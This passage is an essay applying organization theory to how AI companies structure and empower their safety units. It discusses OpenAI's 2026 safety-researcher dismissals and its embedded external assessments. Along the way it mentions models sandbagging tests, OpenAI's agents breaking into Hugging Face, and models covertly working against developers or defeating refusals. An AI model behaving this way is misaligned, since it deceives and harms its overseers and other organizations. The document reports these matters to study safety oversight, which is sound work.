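The prediction also has a weakness that comes from the original studies. A plastics firm that ignored its researchers had fewer new products and lost sales within five years, so its executives had a reason to pay for integrators. The harm a safety unit worries about may fall on people outside the company, or come too late to affect this year's results. An AI company could therefore neglect the integration of its safety unit for a long time and still perform well on every measure Lawrence and Lorsch used.

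## Coordinating devices, from rules to matrix structures

Lawrence and Lorsch tied a firm's need for integrators to the uncertainty of its industry, but this offers limited help to a manager choosing between a weekly meeting and a new department. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design: An Information Processing View*, tried to explain why uncertainty requires one arrangement rather than another.

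The organization theorist Jay Galbraith started from how much information people must handle during the work. If a firm understands a task well, managers can plan most of it beforehand. Otherwise, people learn things along the way that change the schedule or priorities, and someone has to pass on the news and decide again. Galbraith later defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has, a definition that *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) quotes. The wider the gap, the more information people must handle during the work to reach the same standard. One manager can absorb only so much, an idea Galbraith took from the economist Herbert Simon, so a firm with uncertain tasks has to find ways to coordinate without passing everything through a few people.

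Several studies support the link between uncertainty and communication. Daft and Lengel cite a 1976 study in which departments communicated more as their members depended more on each other. Such findings show that people communicate more when the work requires it, but they are weaker evidence that firms perform better when they match their structure to their uncertainty.

### Rules, hierarchy and targets

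Coordination takes the least effort when a firm decides in advance what to do. An AI company might have a rule that it never releases a model with a known, unfixed way of extracting instructions for a biological weapon. When a tester finds such a fault, nobody needs to meet to decide whether to release the model. But a rule covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and new models keep producing unforeseen ones.

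People refer unforeseen cases up the hierarchy to a manager with authority over everyone involved. This works well while such cases are rare. As they become more common, they reach the manager faster than she can settle them, and people wait longer for an answer.

Managers can reduce the number of questions referred up to them by setting targets and leaving the method to each department. For example, the training team might have to get the model to answer fewer than 1% of harmful requests by a certain date, using any method it chooses. As long as every department hits its targets, their work fits together without further discussion. If the training team misses its target, the plans of the product team and the safety unit no longer hold, and the question goes back to managers.

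### Four ways to avoid overload

Galbraith thought that once rules, hierarchy and targets are not enough, a firm could either reduce the amount of information it needs to handle or increase the amount it can handle. He described two strategies of each type.

Slack reduces the need for coordination. If a firm accepts a later date, a larger budget or a less ambitious product, small surprises no longer require a decision. For example, a company that leaves three weeks between the end of safety testing and the launch can absorb a two-week fix without asking the chief executive. The drawback is the three-week delay, which may matter a lot if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

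Self-contained units also reduce the need. The firm gives one group all the specialists that its product requires, so it rarely depends on anyone else. A coding product could have its own testers and its own engineers for filters. But a small group cannot keep an expert on pathogens busy, and the testers would now work for the manager whose launch they might delay. (A later section covers whether safety staff should report separately.)

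The firm can instead invest in better vertical information, such as assistants who write short summaries for executives or a database of open faults. This lets each executive handle more, but only for some kinds of question. Daft and Lengel distinguish uncertainty, where managers lack the answer to a clear question, from equivocality, where they disagree or are confused about what the question is. How often a model complies with a fixed set of harmful requests is uncertain until someone runs the test. Whether the model should help security professionals in ways that would also help criminals is equivocal, and more test results may not settle it. Managers have to talk such questions through. In earlier work, Lengel and Daft reported that managers preferred to discuss ambiguous messages face to face and to put clear ones in writing.

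The remaining strategy is to create lateral relations, which let people in different departments decide together without going through their common boss. This moves the decision to where the information is, but takes more of everyone's time.

Galbraith also argued that a firm that adopts none of these strategies ends up with slack it did not plan, because its performance falls until the information it needs matches what it can handle. When this happens, the safety review will probably suffer before the launch date does.

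### Lateral devices, from cheap to expensive

Galbraith listed the lateral devices roughly from least to most expensive. A firm should go only as far down the list as its uncertainty requires, and it keeps the cheaper devices when it adds a more expensive one.

Direct contact uses the fewest resources. A tester who finds a fault calls the engineer who can fix it, and they agree on what to do. This works only if the tester knows whom to call and the engineer has the time and permission to act.

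If two departments need a lot of contact, one person can act as a liaison. For example, a tester might attend the training team's planning meetings every week. In the earlier example, a liaison would have known that the team had already stopped changing the model.

A task force brings together people from several departments to solve one problem and then dissolves. If an outside researcher publishes a way around the refusals of every model the company sells, people from safety, training, product, security and legal might meet daily for two weeks until they have a fix. If similar problems keep coming up, the company needs a permanent team, such as a group that reviews all planned launches every Monday. Members of a task force or team still answer to their own departments and may have no authority to make commitments on their behalf.

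Even a good team can get stuck if its members see the problem very differently. In that case, a firm may add an integrating role. Integrators in Galbraith's scheme don't supervise anyone's work, so they depend on persuasion.

A linking manager can argue for changes, as an integrator does, but also has formal power, usually over budgets. This power can range from approving other departments' plans to holding the money and buying work from them. In an AI company, computing time may matter as much as money, so a linking manager for safety could hold part of the computing budget for each launch and release it only for plans that include time for testing and repairs.

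The last device is the matrix structure, in which people have two bosses. In a safety unit, for example, a tester could answer to both the head of safety and the manager of a particular launch. The second chain of command adds managers and leads to more disputes.

### When the hierarchy overloads: an example

The choice among these devices depends partly on how many safety questions arise and how many the chief executive has time to settle. As an invented example, suppose she has ten hours a month for safety questions and needs an hour to hear both sides of each, so she can settle ten a month. Suppose also that each launch raises six safety questions that no rule or target answers.

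Of the six questions, a tester and an engineer can settle two by talking to each other, because each knows half of the answer. Two more need people from several departments, for example to choose between a filter and tighter limits on access. One is a trade-off between a repair and the schedule or the computing budget, which a linking manager can decide. The last is whether to accept a serious remaining risk, which only the chief executive can decide.

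The table shows how many questions reach her each month as the company adds devices from left to right.

| Launches per month | Hierarchy alone | Direct contact added | Standing team added | Linking manager added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 72 | 48 | 24 | 12 |

With one launch a month, the chief executive can handle everything herself. With two, she is over her limit, but the company can cope if testers and engineers talk to each other directly. At four, direct contact still leaves her with 16 questions, so the company needs a standing team. At eight, it also needs a linking manager. At twelve, she still faces 12 questions that only she can answer, so the company has to slow down or let someone else accept serious risks.

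The other strategies help less in this example. If better summaries cut her hearing time to half an hour, she could settle 20 questions a month, enough for three launches but not for four. With slack alone, the company could make only five launches every three months.

The load is the number of launches multiplied by the questions each one raises, so when both grow, it grows faster than either. If the company doubles its launches and each new model raises 50% more questions, the load triples. Launches also tend to bunch together. Two in the same week would raise 12 questions, and she has about two and a half hours for them, so she may be overloaded well before the monthly averages suggest it.

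If the company has four launches and relies on the hierarchy alone, 14 of the 24 questions do not get the hour each needs. The chief executive could instead give every question 25 minutes, but that would favor whoever prepared the summary. If she does not reach a question, the launch goes ahead by default. If a rule barred launches with open questions, the company could complete fewer than two launches each month, and product managers would have a strong reason to demand a lighter review or a narrower definition of an open question.

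The example assumes that every device works. If the members of a standing team couldn't make commitments for their departments, the team would send its two questions per launch back up to the chief executive, who would again have 16 questions at four launches.

### How a matrix works

According to Stuckenbruck (1979), in *The Matrix Organization*, the formal matrix grew out of the American aerospace industry in the 1950s and 1960s. Very large projects could have their own organization. Many others were too complex for one engineering department but too small to justify a separate organization, so companies kept their specialist departments and appointed project managers to work across them. Specialists then had both a functional manager, who ran their specialty, and a project manager.

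In an AI company with a matrix structure, the head of safety is the functional manager and the person in charge of a launch is the project manager. The tester assigned to that launch works for both.

Organization charts usually use a solid line for a direct boss and a dotted line for a weaker relation, such as a duty to inform or consult someone. In a balanced matrix, both lines are solid. Many companies that say they have a matrix have one solid line and one dotted line, so it helps to ask which boss decides pay, promotion and daily priorities.

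A common division of responsibilities has the project manager decide what people do, by when and with how much money, while the functional manager decides how they do it and who does it. Stuckenbruck thinks this is too simple, since a good manager on either side will get involved in the other's decisions. In safety testing, for example, the head of safety may be free to choose the tests, but if the launch manager allows two days, a three-day test is no longer an option.

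Pay and promotion are harder to share. Stuckenbruck reports that employees usually see the functional manager as the real boss, because that manager has the most weight in their evaluations and runs the department they return to after the project. Hax and Majluf's 1979 technical report *Organization Design* repeats the argument that one real boss tends to emerge from any matrix. That may be the manager who sits closer, controls the budget, assigns the work, sets the rewards or matters most for the subordinate's career. A tester who sits with the product team may see the launch manager every day while the head of safety decides her promotion.

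When an employee's two bosses give her conflicting instructions, they should first try to negotiate. If they fail, each can take the dispute up his own chain until it reaches someone with authority over both. Stuckenbruck warns that a project manager who appeals too often may look ineffective to top management. Heads of safety presumably run the same risk if they object to every launch, so they may appeal only the worst cases.

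Disputes over priorities also burden the top executive, since every project manager thinks his own project comes first. Some firms therefore appointed a manager of projects to settle priorities at a lower level. Without such an arrangement, a matrix meant to relieve the hierarchy can overload it again. In the example above, the chief executive of a company with eight launches a month can handle only two appeals before she reaches her limit.

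### When a matrix makes sense, and how it fails

Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence, of Lawrence and Lorsch, published a book on the matrix structure in 1977. Hax and Majluf summarize their view that a company should consider a matrix only if outside pressure forces it to attend to two things at once, its managers have to process a great deal of information, and it needs to share scarce resources.

An AI company seems to meet the last two conditions, since its products change quickly and few people can test a model for dangerous abilities. It less clearly meets the condition about outside pressure, because customers and investors push constantly for new products, while regulators, insurers and the public may push for safety only after an incident. If so, the safety side of a matrix has to rely on support from inside the company, which senior managers can withdraw.

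Davis and Lawrence also described nine ways in which a matrix fails. Stuckenbruck lists them:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Power struggles | Managers who share power fight over it |
| Anarchy | The company comes apart under stress, most likely where agreements about who does what are vague |
| Groupitis | Managers think that groups must make every decision |
| Collapse during an economic crunch | Top managers bring back a single chain of command |
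| Excessive overhead | The second chain of command adds cost, at least at first |
| Decision strangulation | Constant consultation and appeals hold up decisions |
| Sinking | The matrix disappears at the top and survives only at lower levels |
| Layering | Matrices form inside other matrices |
| Navel-gazing | People concentrate on internal relations and neglect clients |

Davis and Lawrence admitted that conventional organizations have many of these problems too, but thought the matrix was more vulnerable to them. The list does not show how often each failure occurs.

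Decision strangulation and sinking seem especially relevant to a safety unit. If each filter needs the agreement of two chains of command, product managers will soon complain about delays, and some complaints will be fair. When a matrix sinks, testers and engineers have two bosses, but a safety dispute that is escalated goes to executives who think only about the product.

Collapse during a crunch is harder to apply to AI companies. Davis and Lawrence observed that matrices did well in periods of rapid growth, and the leading AI companies are growing rapidly now. But top managers dropped matrices because they wanted firmer control in a crisis, and a rival's surprise release could feel like a crisis even to a company whose revenue is rising.

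Opinions of the matrix as a whole varied widely. Stuckenbruck, who wrote for project managers, believed that it would work if top managers backed it and everyone accepted it, a claim that is hard to refute because any failure can be blamed on a lack of support. An article in McKinsey Quarterly said that it "often bogs down hopelessly in practice," though consultants have an interest in telling clients that their structure does not work. The list of failures has had a more lasting influence than either opinion. IESE Business School's *Is a matrix organization right for you?* (2015) repeats eight of the nine failures, leaving out sinking, and recommends dual evaluation systems.

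### Which boss should have more influence?

Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen of MIT tested whether the balance of power that advocates recommended was associated with better results. *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* (Katz and Allen, 1981) reports an early version of the study. Katz and Allen sent questionnaires to engineers and scientists in ten organizations, including government laboratories, nonprofits, and aerospace and electronics companies, and more than 2,000 people on 201 project teams replied. Only about half of the teams used any form of matrix, and the analysis covers the 104 in which at least a quarter of the members worked in one.

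On a scale from 1 to 7, team members rated whether the project manager or the functional manager had more influence in four areas. Three were internal to the project: the details of the work, pay and promotion, and staffing. The fourth was influence in the organization as a whole. Katz and Allen averaged the ratings for each team and called a team balanced if its average fell between 3.5 and 4.5. To measure performance, they asked managers at least one level above both bosses whether each project was doing better or worse than they expected. Four or five managers typically rated each project, and they largely agreed.

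Balance between project and functional managers was uncommon. On more than half of the teams, project managers had more say over the details of the work. On almost 80%, members thought that the functional manager had more influence over pay and promotion. Katz and Allen warn of a "paper matrix," in which the chart shows two bosses but engineers notice only the one who seems to control their careers. Appearances are enough to create one. If both managers agree on a raise but only the functional manager announces it, the engineer may conclude that only the functional manager matters.

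Teams performed best when the two managers had about equal influence inside the project. When the three areas of internal influence were taken separately, influence over pay and promotion followed this pattern. Influence over the details of the work did too, but the result fell just short of statistical significance, and influence over the choice of people made no difference. Contrary to what Katz and Allen expected, projects did best when the project manager had more influence in the wider organization, and worst when the two managers had equal influence there.

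Successful projects may have made their managers influential, so Katz and Allen looked separately at project managers with less than two years in the post, which they thought was too short to build a reputation from that project. Average performance followed the same pattern, at 3.56 where the project manager had more influence in the organization, 3.22 where the functional manager did, and 3.07 where they were equal. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a well-connected project manager may also be good at making a project look successful to the executives who rate it.

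Katz and Allen published the final version in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1985, covering 86 teams from nine organizations. Balanced influence over pay and promotion was still associated with better performance. But performance was now best when the project manager had more influence in the organization and the functional manager had more influence over the technical details. The advantage of project managers with organizational influence appears in both versions, but the best way to divide technical influence is less certain.

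Larson and Gobeli (1989) found a similar pattern in a separate study of 546 development projects, *Significance of project management structure on development success*. Projects run through functional departments, or through a matrix in which those departments dominated, were less successful than those with a balanced matrix, a matrix that favored the project manager, or a dedicated team. Projects with a matrix that favored the project manager did better at meeting schedules than those with a balanced matrix.

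These results only partly favor safety units. They suggest that the head of safety should decide how testers test and share decisions about their pay, but that a launch will go better if the launch manager has more power in the company. The studies judged projects by whether executives were satisfied or by whether the work met its schedule and budget. Neither study measured harm to outsiders, and the functional managers were protecting technical quality, which a company usually wants in its own products anyway. An executive who cited this research to justify a weak safety unit would be misusing it.

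### What this predicts for a safety unit

If Galbraith is right, a safety unit loses influence when its company launches products faster than its coordinating devices can settle the questions that launches raise. This can happen even if nobody opposes the unit, because questions still open on the launch date are decided by default when the product ships. A company that doubles its releases and keeps the same weekly meeting has probably reduced its safety unit's influence, even if the unit's formal rights and budget are unchanged. Hiring more testers could make this worse, because they would find more questions for the same few people to answer.

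The choice of device also affects which boss a specialist follows. A tester with a solid line to the launch manager and a dotted line to the head of safety will probably follow the launch manager when the two disagree close to a deadline. The launch manager decides her raise and wants an answer today, while consulting the head of safety takes time. If the solid line runs to the head of safety instead, she can more easily resist pressure from the launch manager, who may then stop inviting her to meetings. The prediction about deadlines is an extrapolation from research on pay and perceived influence, since Katz and Allen did not compare teams close to a deadline with teams far from one.

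Outsiders could check parts of both predictions if companies published how many safety questions were still open at each launch and who set the pay of the people who raised them. The predictions would be less credible if the number of open questions stayed flat while releases sped up and the coordinating devices stayed the same, or if testers with only a dotted-line relationship to the safety unit regularly delayed launches.

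## People who work across organizational boundaries

Galbraith's devices bring a question to someone who can settle it, but that person also has to understand the question, which gets harder as departments specialize. People who work on the same problems every day develop shorthand that makes their own conversations quick and precise but confuses everyone else. An engineer who hears that a model "sandbagged" a test may not know that the testers suspect it of doing badly on purpose.

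Most firms rely on a few people who understand two groups well enough to translate between them. Asking specialists to drop their shorthand would slow them down and blur distinctions they need, and teaching everyone every department's vocabulary would take too much time. Organization theorists call these translators boundary spanners. They carry information and negotiate between a unit and outsiders, whether in other departments or other organizations. A boundary spanner usually belongs to one side, whereas an integrator works for the joint decision. A tester who attends the training team's meetings is a boundary spanner, and so is a safety researcher who deals with outside evaluators.

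### Who becomes a boundary spanner

Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan (1981), in *Boundary Spanning Individuals*, distinguished between obtaining information outside a unit and then passing it on to colleagues in a form they can use. The first step requires contacts outside the unit and the second requires contacts within it, so a researcher who knows many people at other laboratories passes on little of what she learns if her own colleagues don't consult her.

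Tushman and Scanlan studied who talked to whom among professional staff and found that the people who transferred information were those with strong connections both inside and outside the unit. Colleagues also tended to regard these people as technically competent. Lawrence and Lorsch similarly found that managers heeded integrators for their knowledge of the subject. The direction of causation is less clear, since regularly bringing in useful news may itself make a person look competent.

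If the finding holds for safety units, a company cannot create a boundary spanner just by appointing one. It can name a liaison to the training team, but she also needs the engineers there to share information with her and her own colleagues to listen when she reports back. The company would probably do better to find out whom people already consult and give that person the time and permission to do more of this work.

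### What teams do with their outside contacts

Deborah Ancona and David Caldwell (1992), in *Bridging the Boundary*, asked what teams use outside contacts for. They interviewed 38 managers of new-product teams in high-technology companies, examined logs from two of those teams, and then collected questionnaires from the members of 45 other new-product teams. They identified three main kinds of activity:

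| Activity | What team members do | Example in a safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassador | Win support and resources from senior managers, and protect the team from pressure | The head of safety persuades the chief executive to reserve computing time for testing |
| Task coordinator | Settle technical and scheduling questions with other groups, and get their feedback | A tester and an engineer agree on when the testers will receive the model |
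| Scout | Look around for general information about technology, markets and competitors | A researcher asks people at other companies what new attacks they have seen |

The kind of contact mattered for performance as well as the amount. Teams that did more ambassador work got better ratings from managers on keeping to budgets and schedules, and teams that did more task coordination got better ratings for innovation. Teams that did a lot of scouting performed worse, perhaps because teams that keep looking for ideas put off choosing one. Over time, the teams that did well combined ambassador work with task coordination. Ancona and Caldwell thought that good results then made further outside contact easier.

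The study was presented as one that generates hypotheses, so the links it found are suggestive. Senior managers supplied the ratings, as in Katz and Allen's research, so ambassadors may have improved the managers' impressions rather than the product.

However, a safety unit's influence depends partly on that impression. Safety researchers probably find scouting easiest, because many of them have friends at other laboratories and like to read. They may see ambassador work as politics. A unit that scouts well but neglects the other activities will learn a lot about dangers and change few decisions. I would not apply the finding that scouting hurts performance to safety units, though, because a product team can stop searching once it has a good idea, while part of a safety unit's job is to keep searching for harms that nobody has thought of.

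### Different words, different meanings, conflicting interests

Translation does not solve every problem between departments. Paul Carlile studied product development in the car industry, and his *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) distinguishes syntactic, semantic and pragmatic boundaries, which people have to cross in different ways.

At a syntactic boundary, people use different words. Suppose the safety unit grades faults from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, while the training team's tracking software treats 1 as the most urgent. A tester enters a dangerous fault as a 5, and the software puts it at the bottom of the list. A shared scale fixes this without anyone having to give anything up, but only until something new turns up that the scale does not cover.

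At a semantic boundary, people use the same words to mean different things. The training team may say a model "refuses cyberattack requests" because it refused 99% of them in a standard test. The testers may take the phrase to mean that a determined attacker could not get help within a week of trying. Both groups can sign the same document and believe they agree. A boundary spanner who knows what each side means can help by showing the training team an attack that succeeds against a model with a 99% score.

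At a pragmatic boundary, people understand each other but want different things. The engineers accept that the attack works, but they also know that more training will take two weeks and make the model worse at legitimate programming, which is what their managers judge them on. Carlile points out that people have put effort into what they know and how they work, so they are reluctant to change it when someone else would gain. Further explanation does little. The two groups need to negotiate, and it helps to have something both can alter. Engineers use drawings and physical models this way. For a launch, it could be a draft plan that lists each safeguard, the delay it would cause and the risk that would remain.

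Negotiation also requires shared words and meanings, so a group facing a conflict of interests may have to deal with all three boundaries at once. A safety unit that responds to every refusal by writing a clearer memo has probably misjudged which boundary it faces.

### Why boundary spanners lose their own side's trust

The psychologist J. Stacy Adams gave the standard account of the drawbacks of this work in a 1976 handbook chapter on boundary roles. A boundary spanner spends more time with outsiders than her colleagues do. She learns how the outsiders see things and has to explain their position to her colleagues, which can make her sound as if she agrees with it. Her colleagues don't hear most of what she says to outsiders, so they have to guess whether she is still representing them.

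Suspicion can then reinforce itself. If colleagues doubt a negotiator's loyalty, even without cause, they watch her more closely and give her less freedom. She responds by taking a harder line with the outsiders to prove her loyalty, which makes a good agreement less likely. A poor result then seems to confirm that she was the wrong person to send.

If a safety researcher explains the training team's deadlines to the safety unit, his colleagues there may think the product side has won him over. Executives may also wonder what else he told an outside evaluator if he explains the unit's worries to one.

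Raymond Friedman and Joel Podolny (1992), in *Differentiation of Boundary Spanning Roles*, suggested that the strain depends on how a group divides the work. They mapped the ties within and between the union and management teams in a labor negotiation. Some people represented their own team to the other side, and others brought the other side's views in, whereas Adams had written as if one person filled the whole role. The people who handled the business of the negotiation were not always the ones who had built trust with the other team. When a team splits the role this way, no one has to both press its demands and plead for understanding of the opponent, so each person faces less conflict.

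The evidence comes from a single negotiation, and a map of ties shows who talked to whom more directly than it shows how much strain they felt. Splitting the role can also leave the person who brings in news unaware of what the team's representative has just promised.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public at the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the outside evaluation organization that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. This assignment made him a boundary spanner. The reasons for the dismissals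 are disputed.

The three employees have each described what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. He had also spent months raising concerns that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and he believes this was the real reason, The Indian Express (2026) reported from his post. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

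Wang's case is different because it is a dispute over email access, which research on boundary roles does little to explain. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her the access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she told the executive at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

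Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote jointly to OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information about a new model to the press and said they had followed the company's working norms at the time. They called the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and said OpenAI was writing internal policies as it went along. They said Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds their claim that they had coordinated outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

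OpenAI rejects this account. On October 9 its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their letter. They wrote that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It has not published the specific violations and generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the researchers, acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that an employer may have good legal and ethical reasons for this.

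Adams's account fits the researchers' version, since it predicts suspicion of the person who talked most to the evaluator, whatever he told them. But it also fits OpenAI's version, because a person with frequent outside contacts has more opportunities to reveal something he should not. So the theory cannot settle who is right, and neither can the public facts.

The two sides disagree about how clear the rules were, which matters for the theory. OpenAI calls its policies clear. The researchers wrote that employees were now unclear on where they stood, and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. If OpenAI is right, Korbak had a protected way of doing his job and stepped outside it, but if the researchers are right, his job came without that protection. OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it would be reasonable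 to look for explicit rules.

The three also had backgrounds that make people good translators. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a rival company. People with these careers know how outsiders use words and whom to call. In Adams's terms, they also start out closer to the other side than most of their colleagues. OpenAI did not mention the earlier jobs of Balesni, Wang and Korbak in its October 9 statement.

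### The embedded assessors of November 2026

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to pull back from outside evaluators. OpenAI did not end these relationships. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced its agreements with the four outside assessors mentioned earlier, each of which has its own task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
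|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
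| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December; public report |

The terms of these agreements differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one in which Transluce staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited written reasoning. They will also see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

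The strictest rules cover talking to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may speak with. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Apollo may need OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing an employee's statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

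OpenAI can also ask for redactions. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

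Critics compare these terms with a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

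OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House AI accord it signed in September. The critics and the company are partly talking about different promises. thezvi calls the program good news from credible partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

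Firms have ordinary reasons to limit access. Source code and training methods are valuable to competitors, and details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Approving six visitors is also easier than checking everything they might hear on site.

### What a limited channel can carry

Tushman and Scanlan's two steps suggest that the limits will hurt most by restricting informal conversation. Assessors can use documents, models and transcripts to answer the questions they already know to ask, but they learn what else to ask by talking informally with staff. Von Arx made the same point when she said that employees "help you find your blind spots." An approved list could still work well if it includes the people whom colleagues actually consult. If OpenAI chooses people by job title, the assessors may spend their weeks with staff who know the official procedure and miss the engineer who noticed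 something odd.

Each of Carlile's boundaries calls for a different remedy. Access to files and models is probably enough when the difficulty is over words or formats. People need to talk to clear up misunderstandings about meaning, so the assessors without much access to staff may misread what a test was for. Disputes over what to publish are conflicts of interest, and the agreements help with these by letting Transluce take a disagreement to the board committee, whose members do not run the launches, though the committee still has to act.

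Critics give little weight to one advantage of advance approval, which is that an employee on the list can talk to an assessor without having to prove afterward that the conversation was part of the job. If such a list had existed in August, there might have been less to argue about in October. However, the list would need to specify which subjects people may discuss, because permission to meet an assessor doesn't cover revealing everything. Advance approval also makes unapproved contact look worse. An employee with an awkward finding who is not on the list now knows that OpenAI will hear about the conversation, so the rule may discourage the people an assessor would most like to meet.

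Formal confirmation of employees' statements works in a similar way. It turns one person's remark into the company's own account, which takes some pressure off that person. But it also lets the company withhold evidence, and a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement still does not know what the statement said.

Closer access would create a problem for the assessors. Adams's account applies to them too, and they represent the public that relies on their reports. An assessor who shares a floor with OpenAI's researchers for a year may come to see things as they do, or readers may suspect it. Transluce is accepting no payment apart from computing power, equipment and workspace, and will report which of its requests OpenAI declined. Such steps help an outsider keep the public's trust. OpenAI's rules also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.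 Goodfire will find it harder to show its independence, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares its role to contract work, and repeats a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### When outside ties help a safety unit

Outside ties should increase a safety unit's influence by giving it allies and information that the line units lack, such as details of an attack that another company has already seen. Allies help because executives may find it harder to dismiss a warning that an outside evaluator will publish. Regulators can also be allies of this kind, and the next sections discuss them as a source of power.

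The same ties expose the unit's members to suspicion, which grows as the stakes of secrecy rise. I expect a safety unit to keep the benefits of these ties only if the company formally protects the role. The unit would need a written mandate stating what its members may share and with whom, a named person who can quickly answer questions about unclear cases, and more than one employee involved in each outside relationship. Without these protections, the members with the best outside connections will become cautious or leave, and the unit will know less about the outside world even if its budget and rank stay the same. The company could take a while to notice, because cautious members stop calling their contacts long before anyone dismisses them.

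OpenAI's case is weak evidence for this prediction because the facts are disputed and conflict gets more publicity than cooperation. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organizations. A better test would be to follow everyone who serves as a contact for outside evaluators at several companies and compare their promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. If contacts without written protection fared as well as the rest, and went on sharing as much, the prediction would be wrong.

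## How staff specialists influence line managers

Even if a safety researcher knows whom to call on the training team and describes a fault in words the engineers understand, the company may still release the model unchanged. Staff specialists in other industries have long had this problem, and researchers have studied how they deal with it.

### Staff and line in Dalton's plants

Melville Dalton's *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950) describes a struggle over status between staff and line officers in three industrial plants. Staff officers, such as engineers, chemists and personnel specialists, were supposed to give expert advice, and line officers were supposed to take it when it was good. Dalton observed the plants from the inside and also used interviews and company records.

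Some of the trouble between staff and line officers came from differences in background. The staff officers were generally younger, had more schooling, and dressed and spoke differently. Foremen who had learned a process on the shop floor disliked hearing about it from recent graduates. The staff units also had fewer ranks, so ambitious specialists had few chances of promotion and a strong reason to get noticed.

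The staff officers' job also caused conflict because they had to justify their salaries by proposing changes. Line managers felt that a proposal implied they should have thought of it themselves, and carrying it out might expose informal arrangements they preferred to keep quiet. Yet specialists needed the approval of senior line managers to reach the higher staff posts. Staff officers left the plants at a much higher rate than line officers.

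Specialists who succeeded in the plants learned to accommodate line managers. They gained cooperation by overlooking minor violations of rules that staff units had designed and by using some of their own budget to cover line costs. *Managing the Managers* (Dalton, 1955) describes a similar process between a head office and one of its plants. The office imposed a control on the plant's managers, informal groups tried to evade or modify it, and the two sides eventually reached a working adjustment.

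*Organizational Conflict* (Pondy, 1967) treats staff-line conflict, like budgeting and labor negotiations, as bargaining between groups that compete for scarce resources. This description only partly fits the plants Dalton studied, because staff and line there also fought over who looked competent.

Dalton studied three plants in the mid-twentieth century and did not measure whether the advice that line managers resisted was good. Staff and line probably differ less in background at an AI company, where safety researchers and training engineers often have similar degrees. Staff specialists still have to justify their jobs, however, and a tester does so by finding faults in other people's work.

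### How safety professionals spend their time

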